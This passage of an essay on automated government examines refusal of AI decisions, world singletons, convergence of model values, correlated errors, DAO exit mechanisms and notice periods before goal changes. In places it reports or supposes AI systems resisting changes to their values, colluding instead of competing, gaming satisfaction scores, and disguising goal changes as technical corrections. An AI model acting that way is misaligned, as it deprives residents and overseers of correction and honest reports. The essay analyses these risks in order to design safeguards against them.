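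Refusal could have more effect if many people did it, because human decisions are expensive. Suppose a government makes 100,000 decisions a year, and each costs £1 if automated and £40 if made by a human. If 2 percent of people refuse the machine, their cases cost £80,000. If 30 percent refuse, their cases cost £1.2 million, which gives the government a reason to ask what they dislike. It also gives the government a reason to make the refusal form hard to find or make people wait eight months for a human decision. As with emigration, refusal would work only if people acted together and the government cared about the expense.

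Even a perfect opt-out would not cover many of the most important choices, because these laws apply only to decisions about particular people. An AI administrator that moved money from a northern clinic to a southern one, or lowered the target for waiting times, would change thousands of lives without deciding anybody's case. A patient whose northern clinic closed as a result would have no decision about herself to refuse.

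## What happens if every place is governed by the same AI?

The patient whose northern clinic closed could look for a region whose administrator had kept its clinics open. But if the same AI governed every region, it would run the health service with the same goal wherever she moved.

This could happen in three ways. One authority could take control of the whole world. Separate governments could adopt the same AI system, or different systems that pursue the same ends. Or their administrators could start out as rivals and learn that competing doesn't benefit them.

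### A single world authority

Immanuel Kant thought that a world of separate states, even one always close to war, was better than a world under one ruler. In the *First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, part of a 1795 essay, he argued that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and eventually collapse into anarchy. He expected differences of language and religion to keep peoples apart, and hoped that states would reach a lasting peace by balancing one another.

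Automation weakens part of this argument. An AI administrator could apply a rule identically in every village and check the results the same day, whereas a king in 1795 couldn't see what his governor was doing a thousand miles away. Machine translation also lowers the language barrier. A world despotism run by AI might therefore be as bad as Kant feared and never collapse.

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order in which a single agency makes the decisions at the highest level. That agency can defeat any threat to its supremacy and control major matters such as taxation. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a sufficiently powerful machine would all be singletons. A singleton needn't run everything, and Bostrom imagines one so discreet that people would hardly notice it.

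Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually, partly because people have organised themselves in ever larger groups, from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states. But large units also break up. The United Nations has grown from 51 members to 193 since 1945, mostly because colonies became independent. The political scientist Alexander Wendt is more confident than Bostrom and has called a world government "inevitable", according to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008).

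The economist Bryan Caplan wrote *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited. In a passage he reproduced on Econlib (2008), he estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand, though he admitted that this involved guesswork. He also warned that people who want a world government to protect them from other catastrophes could be helping to bring this one about.

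Somin, drawing on Caplan, argued on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy that a totalitarian world government could outlast earlier totalitarian regimes because no rival government could overthrow it and no freer society would exist to show its subjects an alternative. Still, he guessed that a world government would have far less than a 50 percent chance of becoming totalitarian within a century or two.

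A democratic world government would have a milder version of the same problem. In the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, Somin argues that people harmed by its policies couldn't escape them by moving, and that voters would find it even harder to monitor than a national government. Voice would be the only check left, and each person would have one vote among billions.

### Many governments, similar models

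Governments could also arrive at uniform AI rule through their purchases, since few companies build the most capable AI models and many governments would probably share a supplier. Similarly, Bostrom suggested that a singleton could form without a ruler if all advanced cultures came to accept the same values. Whether shared suppliers would have that effect depends on how alike their models are.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 language models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning. Answers from different models scored 0.71 to 0.82 on average, whereas answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 gave answers almost as similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o (0.81) as to those of a model from Alibaba, a Chinese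 rival (0.82).

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reply that any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary. An answer that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief express different ideas, yet such pairs typically score about 0.7 for similarity. Between 20 and 32 percent of them passed the 0.8 mark that Jiang and colleagues had used as a sign of convergence. The original study's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, though less than first reported. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and nobody has measured how similar their answers would be.

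AI models' preferences are evidence about the goals they might pursue in government. *Utility Engineering* (2025) had models choose between pairs of outcomes and inferred from their choices how much each model valued each outcome. More capable models had more similar values. The paper suggests this may be because companies train their models on much of the same text. More capable models were also less willing to accept future changes to their values.

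In tests using the same method, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life. If every government relied on that model and left this preference uncorrected, nobody could move to a place whose government valued lives more equally. But a model's choices between short descriptions may be a poor guide to how it would run a hospital.

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared models' answers to a questionnaire for Swiss election candidates with their choices when given a real decision. On the questionnaire, 66 models from five countries were all in the same centre-left area, and their country of origin made no detectable difference. The leading models of 19 families agreed with one another more than politicians in the same party did (92.3 against 88.6 on a scale of 100).

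Barmettler then gave eight leading models the official booklets on 48 Swiss referendums and asked them to vote. Grok voted yes only 3 times and Mistral only 8, while none of the others differed significantly from an even split. Agreement with the actual results ranged from 60 to 98 percent, although the best score may be inflated, since the model could have read about past results during training. Models with similar stated principles could therefore govern differently. A resident might gain something by moving from an administrator that rejects nearly every reform to one that accepts half of them, though the change may not be one she wants.

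Models can also differ from one another without representing most people's preferences. Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, put the same ten dilemmas to 1,649 Americans and a set of leading models. Each dilemma forced a choice between two of five values: safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. In one, a user with little savings wants help writing a resignation letter after a bad day at work. The AI can write it immediately, which respects the user's autonomy, or discuss the consequences first.

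None of the 23 models that answered consistently enough put autonomy or helpfulness first, although 37 percent of the people did. In five of the six model families, newer versions gave autonomy less weight than older ones. Mitic and colleagues estimate that the models cover about 2 percent of the range of value mixtures that people hold. That figure makes the models look narrower than they are, because the range has four dimensions and the models cover about 39 percent of people's spread along each. If all the models were identical, the range they cover (their convex hull) would shrink to a single point.

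How far apart the systems are matters more than how many there are. By the same calculations, people choosing between two systems, one devoted to honesty and one to autonomy, would end up 47 percent closer to their ideal than people choosing among all 23. This result depends on a simple measure of fit, and few people would want a government devoted only to honesty.

Other studies also find that models tend to have similar values and political leanings, with exceptions. According to *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), most leading models come closest to the same human value profile, which only 10.5 percent of World Values Survey respondents share. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), seven of eight models leaned left to a similar degree, while Grok leaned slightly, but not significantly, right. But *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports that models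 from the same company tend to set similar priorities in hard choices between values, which suggests that each company's training affects those priorities.

These studies show that models are more alike than people are, but not interchangeable. They mostly test models without special instructions, whereas a government would write its own. Two governments that gave the same model different goals would have different policies. But a shared model may interpret a vague goal, such as prosperity, the same way in every country.

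### Refused by everyone

Governments that share a model also share its mistakes. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman made the general argument in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022). They argue that when many employers use the same algorithm, or different ones built from the same data, the same person may be rejected by all of them for no good reason. They don't find a single arbitrary decision by an algorithm especially troubling in itself, since employers often reject people for silly reasons and the applicant can try the next one.

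Suppose that two countries each wrongly refuse 10 percent of the qualified people who apply to live there, and that everyone applies to both.

| How the two systems' errors are related | Refused by neither | Refused by one | Refused by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| Partly shared (correlation of 0.5) | 85.5% | 9% | 5.5% |
| The same system | 90% | 0% | 10% |

Suppose each country wrongly refuses one in ten qualified applicants. If two countries use the same system, fewer people are wrongly refused at least once than if the countries' errors were independent, but ten times as many are refused by both. The gap widens with more countries. If five countries made independent errors, only one qualified applicant in 100,000 would be refused by all of them, compared with one in ten if they all used the same system.

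Errors are rarely independent, even among human officials, who often share prejudices. If every country uses the same AI, one repair fixes a fault everywhere, but somebody has to notice the fault first. A different answer from another country is a good way to notice it. Someone who appealed a refusal to a body using the same AI would probably get the same answer.

### Administrators that learn not to compete

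Governments could use different AI systems with different goals and still give residents nowhere better to go. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues let simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. Each program was rewarded only for its own profit, with no way to communicate and no instruction to cooperate, but the programs usually settled on prices well above the competitive level.

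The researchers then forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its price too, and both gradually returned to the high price. Each had learned to punish undercutting, which made undercutting unprofitable.

These programs needed a huge number of rounds to learn this, and a real market might change long before they finished, but later work makes that less reassuring. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that pricing agents based on language models reached high prices quickly, and that harmless-looking phrases in their instructions affected how high the prices went. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations and found that, in places with two or three stations, profit margins rose only where all of them seemed to have adopted pricing software.

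Administrators could get stuck in the same way. Suppose two neighbouring regions both have short medical appointments, and each administrator scores 10 a year on its own goal. If one lengthened its appointments, patients would move there, and it would score 13 that year. The next year the other would do the same, and the patients would go home. From then on both would score 8, because long appointments are expensive. The administrator that moved first would gain 3 once and lose 2 in every later year.

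An administrator that cared only about this year would make the improvement. One that values each year's score at a fraction δ of the year before would leave both sets of patients with six-minute appointments if δ is at least 0.6, because the later losses, 2δ/(1 − δ) in total, would then equal or outweigh the gain of 3. In Clark and colleagues' tax example, patience made a government listen to people who could leave, but here it has the opposite effect.

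The pricing experiments suggest that AI administrators might collude without the agreements that Brennan and Buchanan expected governments to make, in which case a law against such agreements wouldn't stop them. Nobody has tested this with governments. Collusion usually becomes harder as the number of competitors grows, which is a reason to have many regions and to let people found new ones. But residents move between regions much more slowly than petrol buyers switch stations, so an administrator gains less in the first year from improving its service. That makes it easier for competing administrators to leave their services as they are.

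### Refuge, comparison, experiment and outside help

Bostrom lists several ways in which other states limit the damage when one state goes wrong, none of which would apply to a bad singleton. People can emigrate from the failing state, and its reformers can point to places that do better. Rival states may overtake it, intervene in it, or produce inventions that spread into it.

Edward Gibbon wrote in his 1776 history of the Roman Empire that once a single person ruled it, "the world became a safe and dreary prison for his enemies". A European of Gibbon's time who angered a king could escape by crossing a border.

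People also lose the means to see that something is wrong. East Germans could watch West German television, so they knew how people lived a few miles away. If every health service in the world offered six-minute appointments, patients might assume that was how long an appointment takes.

Variety also limits the damage from a mistake. Around 1960, doctors in West Germany, Britain and many other countries were prescribing thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. In the United States, a drug reviewer named Frances Kelsey kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence and never approved the drug, which spared most American families. A single world regulator might have reasoned like Kelsey and spared everyone, but if it had reasoned like the others, many more children would have been harmed. With separate regulators, at least some people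 escape a mistake, and the others can learn from them. Narang and colleagues propose that an administrator that knows only its own residents consult its competitors, but it would learn nothing from competitors that were copies of itself.

Outside help disappears as well. West Germany could buy the freedom of East German prisoners because it was a different state with different aims, and Romer's guarantor would have had to be one too.

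How much people lose depends on how uniformity came about. If a hundred independent governments happen to use the same model, each still has its own courts and police and can cancel its contract. If one finds a flaw and changes supplier, the others can see what happens. Under a singleton, where one government rules everywhere, only that government could correct its mistakes.

### Did refuge work in early modern Europe?

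People who argue that competing states protect dissenters usually cite Europe between about 1500 and 1800. Joel Mokyr, in *A Culture of Growth* (2016), argues that thinkers with unpopular ideas could move from one state to another, and that rulers rarely managed to cooperate in suppressing them. Walter Scheidel, in *Escape from Rome* (2019), argues that Europe later prospered partly because nobody rebuilt the Roman Empire there. *The Hive or the Archipelago*, a polemical online essay against world government, credits the historian Ralph Raico with a similar claim, that subjects fled harsh princes for the state next door, but gives no evidence of its own.

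John Locke's exile supports the claim about refuge. He fled England for the Dutch Republic in 1683 and went into hiding when the English government asked the Dutch to hand him over. He returned in 1689, after the Glorious Revolution, and published the works that made him famous.

The Huguenots, who were French Protestants, are a harder test of whether exit can check a government's goals. In 1685 Louis XIV outlawed their religion and forbade ordinary believers to leave. Well over 100,000 left anyway. The Dutch, the English and the ruler of Brandenburg took them in, and Brandenburg offered tax exemptions because it wanted their skills. Refuge saved many people, but most Huguenots stayed in France, and the king's goal didn't change. The monarchy didn't legally recognize Protestants until 1787.

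Moving to another state also fails to protect people when that state shares the goal they are fleeing. In 1553 the Spanish physician Michael Servetus, who rejected the doctrine of the Trinity, escaped from prison in Catholic France. He went to Protestant Geneva, where the authorities recognised him and burned him alive. Catholics and Calvinists disagreed about much, but both thought heretics like Servetus should die. Later in the century, people with similar views could live fairly safely in Poland and Transylvania.

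Historians disagree about whether fragmentation made Europe rich, and the competing states fought one another almost constantly, with terrible losses. The narrower claim that some dissenters survived because they could cross a border is well supported. It holds best for scholars, merchants and skilled craftsmen, since many peasants had no legal right to leave their lord's land. Mokyr adds that refugees could keep working because scholars across Europe read the same books and wrote to one another, often in Latin. Without this shared culture, political division would have helped them much less.

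### The case for uniformity

Moving away doesn't protect people from a danger that reaches everywhere. If one region's administrator licensed a careless laboratory and a deadly virus escaped, people on other continents would die too. Bostrom argues for a good singleton because of problems like this. He thinks a single authority could stop arms races and prevent a state or small group with a decisive technological lead from using that lead to harm everyone else.

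Uniform rules can also prevent the damage that competition does. The two regions that undercut each other's factory tax could have kept all their clinic money by agreeing on a common minimum. More than 140 countries have agreed to a minimum tax on large companies for much the same reason. *The Hive or the Archipelago* counts this tax as a step towards a world with no exits, but nurses in the two regions would probably welcome a common minimum because it would protect clinic funding.

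Some protections should apply everywhere because the people who need them most can't leave. A child, a carer or a chronically ill person gains little from knowing that another region treats people like them decently, but a basic right that every government must respect protects them where they are. Requiring such rights everywhere also removes no useful options, since nobody benefits from being able to choose a region that tortures prisoners.

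Cooperation between states doesn't require a single AI system or a world government. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, states agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations has since joined while keeping its own government. This supports Somin's view that we don't need world government to solve the world's problems. Kant also allowed for a federation that would prevent wars between states without merging them.

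States can break or leave treaties. The ozone treaty could work despite a few cheats, but if a single cheat could kill billions of people with a new weapon, a treaty might not be enough, and Bostrom's argument for a singleton would be much stronger. Caplan would reply that a singleton could be worse than the danger it is meant to prevent. Neither can show which danger is greater, because that depends on weapons and methods of control that don't exist yet.

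Supporters of uniformity can also argue that if an AI administrator had found the right goals, variety would only leave some people living under worse ones. But people want different things, and in the earlier example of three groups with different ideal health policies, adding a second government greatly reduced the average loss. A singleton could get some of this benefit by allowing variety under its rule, as Bostrom suggests a good one might, but it could end that variety at any time.

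### Many closed societies

Having many governments isn't enough to give people a choice. *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (Ramsahoye, 2026) starts from the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea that the best world would contain many different communities, which people could join and leave. Ramsahoye then sorts possible futures by integrity, which is how well each society preserves its way of life over generations, and permeability, which is how easily people and ideas cross its borders.

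| | Borders nearly closed | Borders open |
|---|---|---|
| **Societies keep their character** | Many sealed societies | Many distinct societies that people can move between |
| **Societies lose their character** | Stagnation, with no outside influence to end it | One culture spreads everywhere |

A good future needs both different societies and the freedom to move between them. If the same AI governs every place, as in a world where a single culture has taken over, even people who are free to move will find the same goals wherever they go. People in a sealed society are hardly better off. If they can't leave, a hundred governments with different goals give them no more choice than one government would.

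Exit bans, like those in Eritrea, produce this situation one country at a time. Ramsahoye thinks advanced AI could make it widespread, because states might close themselves off to keep out foreign propaganda and software. Aaron Aggarwal points out that the barriers that protect a society from a dominant culture also trap its members, silence dissent and keep out ideas it could learn from. For example, a government that feared its residents were absorbing a foreign AI model's values could block foreign AI assistants. Patients there would then have one fewer way to learn how long appointments last abroad.

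Closed borders do less harm if news can still cross them. East Germans who couldn't leave could still compare their lives with life in the West, which gave them something to demand. Ramsahoye's sealed societies shut out information as well as people, so their residents can't leave or make that comparison.

Ramsahoye's remedy is a democratic world federation that guarantees everyone the freedom to move between societies and lets dissatisfied groups found new ones. It could take non-violent action against a society that locked its members in. But a federation able to open every border would have much of a singleton's power, and nobody could leave the federation itself. Ramsahoye doesn't settle how to prevent it from imposing its own goals. The table only sorts possible futures and doesn't show how likely any of them is. It also doesn't define how open a border has to be, and the Huguenots escaped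 through borders that were officially closed to them.

### What can safely be the same everywhere

A rule is a good candidate for uniformity if differences between places mainly harm outsiders or make it harder for people to compare places and move between them. Examples include limits on dangerous laboratories and cross-border pollution, minimum taxes on profits that companies can easily shift, and a short list of basic rights, including the right to leave. These should be minimum standards, so that any government can exceed them.

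Common definitions are useful. If every region counted hospital waits from the day a doctor referred the patient, an administrator couldn't shorten the official figure by keeping people off the list, and patients could compare regions fairly. But every administrator would then focus on improving the same number, so other bodies need to be free to publish different measures, such as how long appointments last.

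Governments should continue to differ in how they rank competing goals. Reasonable people disagree about whether shorter waits are worth shorter appointments, and one region's answer does little harm to the next. The systems that decide appeals and applications from foreigners should also differ between places, because a shared error does the most damage there. Governments could share the same underlying model for routine work, such as translating letters, with little risk.

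Even if each government wrote its own goals for the shared AI model, it would still need to control when that model changed. Otherwise, the supplier could alter the goals of a hundred governments at once by updating the model overnight.

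## How can a right to leave be built into an automated government?

A government that relies on a supplier's model could insist on time to test each update and the right to refuse it. Its residents could have a similar right to be told before the AI administrator's goals change, and a real chance to leave first. Some online organisations already work roughly this way.

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group whose members pool money and vote on how to use it, while computer programs hold the money and carry out the votes. The programs run on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep and no single person can alter. Members vote with tokens, which they can usually buy and sell. *The Constitutions of Web3* (2024), a study of DAOs' founding documents, lists the right to leave among the few rights that DAOs write into code. This right usually lets members take their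 assets with them.

These programs follow fixed rules and don't pursue goals of their own. But they show what happens when people can leave without an official's permission.

### Leaving with one's share

Moloch DAO, which funds software for the Ethereum blockchain, calls its exit right "ragequit". Its members hold shares in a common fund, and it pays for work by issuing new shares, which makes everyone else's worth slightly less. A decision goes through these steps:

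1. A member proposes issuing shares to somebody.
2. Members vote for seven days, and a simple majority of the votes cast decides.
3. If the proposal passes, nothing happens for another seven days. Anyone who voted no, or didn't vote, can hand in her shares during this time and take the matching fraction of the fund. Those who voted yes have to stay.
4. The program issues the new shares.

In Moloch DAO's own example, the fund holds $100 million, there are 100 shares, and a proposal would issue one more. Half the members object and leave with $50 million. The new share now takes about 2 percent of what remains instead of 1 percent, so only the proposal's supporters bear the burden of issuing it. The proposal fails if departures would more than triple the burden on those who stay.

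The rule also protects members from theft. If a majority voted itself a huge number of new shares, everyone else could leave with their money within the week, and the majority would own a larger part of a fund containing only its own money. The documentation of Baal, software for running such organisations, describes ragequit as "a way for a DAO to feel pain". The rule makes an organisation depend on its members, whatever their work is worth.

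Moloch DAO favours rejecting a good proposal over accepting a faulty one, according to Consensys' *The LAO* (2020), an audit of a related organisation. That preference suits an investment club, but a government also does harm when it blocks a good vaccine.

### A compulsory delay

An exit window is a required delay between announcing a new version of a program and running it, so that users who dislike the change can leave first. It matters most for rollups, services that process Ethereum transactions cheaply on a separate network. Users lock their money in a program on Ethereum, and the companies running the rollup can often replace that program.

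L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework*, which rates rollups, calls for giving users at least 7 days to leave before most upgrades for the middle rating and 30 days for the top one. At the top rating, operators may skip the delay only to fix errors that the blockchain can prove, such as two contradictory results both passing its checks.

Few rollups give users time to withdraw before an upgrade takes effect. Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups*, examined 129 projects and found that about 86 percent allowed instant upgrades with no exit window. Operators could freeze withdrawals in about half of the projects.

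IPTF, a group that publishes design guidance for Ethereum, points out that an operator who can change the program instantly can also remove the exit. Withdrawing also uses up part of any notice period before a change. Some rollups hold withdrawals for about a week to let others check for fraud, so ten days' notice leaves users about three days to hear about the change and decide, and seven days' notice leaves none.

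### Lido's growing delay

Lido lets people lock up ether, Ethereum's currency, to help run the network in return for a reward. Customers receive a token called stETH, which represents their deposit. Holders of a different token, LDO, have the votes and can raise the fees that customers pay, so customers are much like residents without a vote.

Customers can leave, but the developer skozin gives three reasons in *LDO+stETH dual governance (continuation)* why this protects them poorly. Ethereum processes withdrawals through a single queue, which can take weeks or months when it is busy. Many customers have tied up their tokens elsewhere, for example in lending schemes. Most also don't know enough to judge a technical decision. A fixed delay can't guarantee that everyone gets out, because nobody knows in advance how long the queue will be.

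Lido therefore lets customers lengthen the delay when they object to a decision. Since 4 July 2025, according to Lido's *Dual Governance*, they have been able to lock their stETH in a program that LDO holders don't control. The more stETH they lock, the longer the decision waits.

| Share of all stETH locked in protest | What happens to the decision |
|---|---|
| Under 1% | It can take effect after the normal wait of three or four days |
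| 1% | It waits at least five more days |
| 4% | It waits about 18 days |
| 10% | It waits 45 days, and then no decision can take effect until the objectors have left with their ether |

LDO holders can cancel the disputed decision during the delay, and the objectors can then take back their tokens and stay. Customers already in the withdrawal queue can add their claims to the protest, which gives those behind them more time to leave. Customers with a tenth of the deposits can thus use the threat of leaving as a formal veto, even though they have no vote.

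Customers must lock up their money to object. If the protest reaches 10 percent and the objectors leave, their money stays locked for another 60 to 180 days, according to Lido's *Guide to Dual Governance*. Skozin considered letting customers prove what they owned without locking it, but thought this would let anyone paralyse the organisation for free. Even with the lock, one forum member worried that rival services could use the 1 percent threshold to slow Lido down. Skozin also expected the first few percent of unhappy customers to leave instead of objecting, because leaving requires no coordination.

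On 21 July 2025, less than three weeks after the launch, Lido logged a report of a bug in the scheme that could have let anyone prolong the leaving period. *DG weakness reported through Immunefi (funds not at risk)* explains that this could have blocked both the organisation's decisions and the leavers' claims to their money. The bug could have had this effect only during a mass exit, and a fix was running by 12 September.

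Humans can also break a deadlock. Lido's *Dual Governance 101* describes a committee of outsiders that can force through stuck decisions after a long paralysis if two of its three groups agree. Lido argues that the scheme deters hostile changes even if nobody ever triggers it, which may be true but is hard to check.

### How Nouns DAO split

Nouns DAO auctions one cartoon token a day and puts the proceeds into a treasury that token holders control by voting. It paid for a Super Bowl commercial with Bud Light and for the naming of a rare frog in Ecuador. In May 2023 the treasury held about $55 million. Some members thought the spending had gone too far, and many cited proposals to buy an Alien CryptoPunk, a collectible image, for millions of dollars.

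Under the organisation's rule for such disputes, holders of 20 percent of the tokens could agree to split off and take their share of the treasury into a new organisation. On 15 September 2023, holders of 472 of the 846 tokens did so, taking more than $27 million with them, according to ChainCatcher's *All DAO organizations are either forking or on the path to forking* and Blockworks' *Nouns DAO fork loses half its treasury in 3 days*.

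Most of them didn't want a new organisation. It allowed members to cash out, and within three days holders of 294 tokens had done so, at nearly $50,000 each. Fernau, in *Nouns NFT Holders Opt To 'Rage Quit' Through New Fork*, reports that they took over $14 million and left nearly $11 million behind. The original organisation kept $22.8 million. (These sums don't add up exactly, probably because the dollar price of ether was moving.)

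Five people cashed in 152 of the 294 tokens. A member who stayed told Fernau that two-thirds of the original holders had stayed too. Nouns DAO therefore lost most of its tokens but, by that account, kept most of its original holders.

Some of the holders who left probably cared more about the price than the spending. CoinDesk's *NounsDAO Barrels Toward Treasury Split After NFT Holders Rally for 'Rage Quit'* (2023) put each token's claim on the treasury at about $59,600, more than holders could get by selling. Even at the actual payout of nearly $50,000, a trader who bought a token for $45,000 and left with the others would have made almost $5,000, whatever they thought of the spending.

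*Repeated Auctions with Speculators* (Eschenbaum and Greber, 2025) models these auctions with some bidders, the speculators, who want a token only for the payout. Speculators can force a split when the treasury is large compared with what ordinary members would pay for a token and the threshold is low. In one simulation with ten original members, a treasury worth 20 times the most any member would pay, and a threshold of 10 percent, a split was certain. Raising the threshold to 50 percent prevented it.

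They also tested remedies. Making leavers wait for their money or keeping back part of their share makes leaving less attractive to speculators. Paying leavers no more than they put in gives speculators nothing to gain. Committing to spend the treasury quickly enough also works, but the members who objected to the spending would not have liked this remedy.

The remaining members did not become more inclined to save after the split. Within weeks somebody proposed a rule that would force the organisation to keep spending its treasury, and more members left. According to Blockworks' *Nouns DAO is forking again*, this second split involved 62 tokens, and early withdrawals came to about $3.2 million. By March 2025 the treasury held about $6 million. Many of the members most likely to vote against spending had gone, much like the demanding parents in Hirschman's school. Their departure greatly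 reduced what the organisation could spend but seems to have left its goal unchanged.

That wasn't necessarily a bad result for the members. The leavers got their money, and the rest had an organisation they agreed with. Maria Shen, an investor whom Fernau interviewed, thought most people had benefited because nobody was "being held hostage".

### Where the comparison breaks down

Leaving a jurisdiction is harder than leaving Nouns, which a holder could do by approving a few transactions. A resident may have to sell a home, find work, and move children to new schools. A resident must also find another place to live, whereas a Nouns holder can keep her ether without joining another organisation.

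A hospital can't be divided as easily as money. If half a region's residents left and took half the health budget, the hospital would still need a roof and an emergency department, and each remaining patient would have to pay more for them. In Moloch DAO, the extra cost of a ragequit falls on people who voted for the decision and chose to stay. In a region, it would also fall on many of the people ragequit ought to protect, such as children, carers and patients who voted against the decision and couldn't leave.

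The delays transfer better because they don't require taking anything from the people who stay. But a delay does little for someone who could never afford to move, so it also matters how much of her life she has to give up to change government.

### Changing government without moving

Robert Nozick set out the best-known ideal of free exit in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that no single society could be best for people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and Moses. He imagined that each person could create any world she liked, and that everyone in it could leave to create their own. A world is stable if nobody in it would rather live in another. In a stable world, each person gets roughly what her presence is worth to the others. If she took much more, they would leave for a world without her, and if she got much less, people in another world would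 offer her more.

Nozick thought the closest real arrangement to his model of utopia was a framework in which people set up communities and nobody can force others to join. A community could be as strict as it liked with its own members. A central authority would stop communities from attacking one another and enforce each person's right to leave. Nozick worried about children who grew up without hearing of any alternative.

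In his stable worlds, people are treated well because others want them there. A patient with an expensive illness could be free to leave any community but find none that would take her in.

The economists Bruno Frey and Reiner Eichenberger proposed a more practical system in *The New Democratic Federalism for Europe* (1999). They wanted a separate government for each task, such as schools, health or water, covering whatever area suits that task. These governments would overlap, so neighbours could belong to different ones. People or whole towns could change membership, members could vote on policy, and each government could raise its own taxes. Frey and Eichenberger called them functional, overlapping and competing jurisdictions. Some Swiss cantons already have school districts that raise their own taxes and have different boundaries from the municipalities.

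This scheme addresses two of the main weaknesses of moving away. A patient who wanted long appointments could join a health authority that offered them and keep her house, job and police force. Her departure would also show what she objected to, because she would have left only the health service.

A right to leave can't cover every service, since neighbours breathe the same air and rely on the same police. Choice also tends to separate healthy people from sick ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 residents are ill and cost £10,000 a year each, while the other 900 cost £500 each. If they shared the cost equally, everyone would pay £1,450. If the healthy 900 formed their own authority, they would pay £500 each and the sick would pay £10,000. The Netherlands and Switzerland, where people choose between health insurers, use a formula to move money towards insurers with sicker members. An AI administrator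 might exploit such a system by predicting illness better than the formula does and recruiting people for whom the payments are too high.

### Notice before a change of goals

A compulsory notice period between changing an AI administrator's goals and applying the change would address both overnight updates by a supplier and policy changes that a government makes after people have moved in. The notice has to be longer than the time it takes to leave. If selling a house and finding a job takes nine months, six months' notice gives hardly anyone time to go, while a year's notice gives people three months to decide.

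A year's notice also helps people who can't leave, because they can protest before the harm begins, but it delays good changes too. Emergencies need an exception. A government can rarely prove an emergency as clearly as a blockchain can prove an error, so emergency changes could lapse after 60 days unless parliament confirmed them.

An administrator could avoid the delay by presenting a new goal as a technical correction. For example, retraining could change how much weight the system gives to shorter waits, even though the law still lists them as a goal. An outside auditor could run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 past cases and require notice if more than, say, 2 percent of decisions changed. The administrator might then split a large change into ten small ones, so the auditor should compare each new version with the last one residents were notified of.

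The government would also need to keep the old version of its model running for the whole year. A supplier that switched it off would end the notice period early. Garrido Merchán (2026) argues in *The Dignity-Centric Stack* that a dominant supplier free to withdraw what it provides has leverage over those who depend on it, unless others can replace it.

### Portable rights and moving grants

Portable pensions and records solve the problem of the nurse whose job offer wasn't worth the pension she would lose. European Union rules already provide some of this portability. If a country requires ten years of contributions and she has only eight there, her years in other member countries count towards the ten, and each country pays its part of the pension.

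An automated administrator could obstruct a resident who wants to leave by sending her medical records late, or in a format her new hospital can't read. It could also treat her request for the records as a sign that she plans to leave, and try to change her mind. An independent body could hold pensions and copies of medical records, and keep requests confidential. The resident should decide what the body sends, because a government that sees an expensive illness in her file may refuse to admit her.

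Moving grants, like the vouchers Taylor proposes, would help poorer people afford to leave. But a government that wants to be rid of its critics or its sick might target the grants at them and press them to accept. An independent body should therefore run this scheme too, and open it to everyone on the same terms.

Grants could also attract people who arrive only to collect one, as the Nouns payout did. Eschenbaum and Greber's remedy is to pay out no more than a person has paid in, but this would give the least to the poor, whom the grants are meant to help. A minimum period of residence, perhaps three years, would discourage most people from coming for the money, though it would exclude newcomers who had made a bad choice in moving there.

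### Guaranteed places elsewhere

A right to leave one country doesn't include a right to enter another, so governments could agree in advance to admit a certain number of one another's residents. Australians and New Zealanders have been able to live and work in each other's countries for decades.

If a region of two million people had 20,000 guaranteed places a year and 60,000 residents objected to a new goal, the last of them would wait until the third year. With only one year's notice, most of them could not leave before the goal took effect. Lido faced the same problem with Ethereum's withdrawal queue, and its solution would work here too. The delay before a goal took effect would grow with the number of people applying to leave.

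An administrator could satisfy the rule by choosing a partner whose system had the same goals, which would leave residents nothing to gain by moving, so at least one partner should use a system with different goals. A partner could also fill its places with only healthy engineers, so a lottery could allocate the places instead.

### Counting and asking the people who left

If an administrator is scored on average satisfaction, its score rises when unhappy people leave. Keeping leavers' last survey answers in the average solves this problem, but it also gives the administrator a reason to improve those answers. It might give a patient a quick operation the month before the survey, or hold back bad news until after it. It could also record people who have emigrated as temporarily absent. Averaging several years of answers would make it harder to influence the score by timing good and bad news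 around the survey, and comparing the figures with other countries' arrival records would expose false records of absence.

Departures alone don't show what people objected to, so an outside body could ask those who leave. Official migration statistics are a poor substitute. For many years Britain estimated migration partly from a passenger survey that asked people their main reason for moving and sorted the answers mostly into work, study and family. A better survey would contact people six months after they left, when they no longer needed anything from the old government, and ask whether a particular policy had influenced them. It should put the same questions to a random sample of people who stayed, and also ask whether they would have left if they could.

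The administrator could still influence the answers. People with parents in the old region may fear for them if they answer candidly. The government might also insist on approving the questions, or persuade people as they leave that high rents drove them away. The survey body would need its own funding and a way to contact people without the administrator's address list.

### A departure level that forces a review

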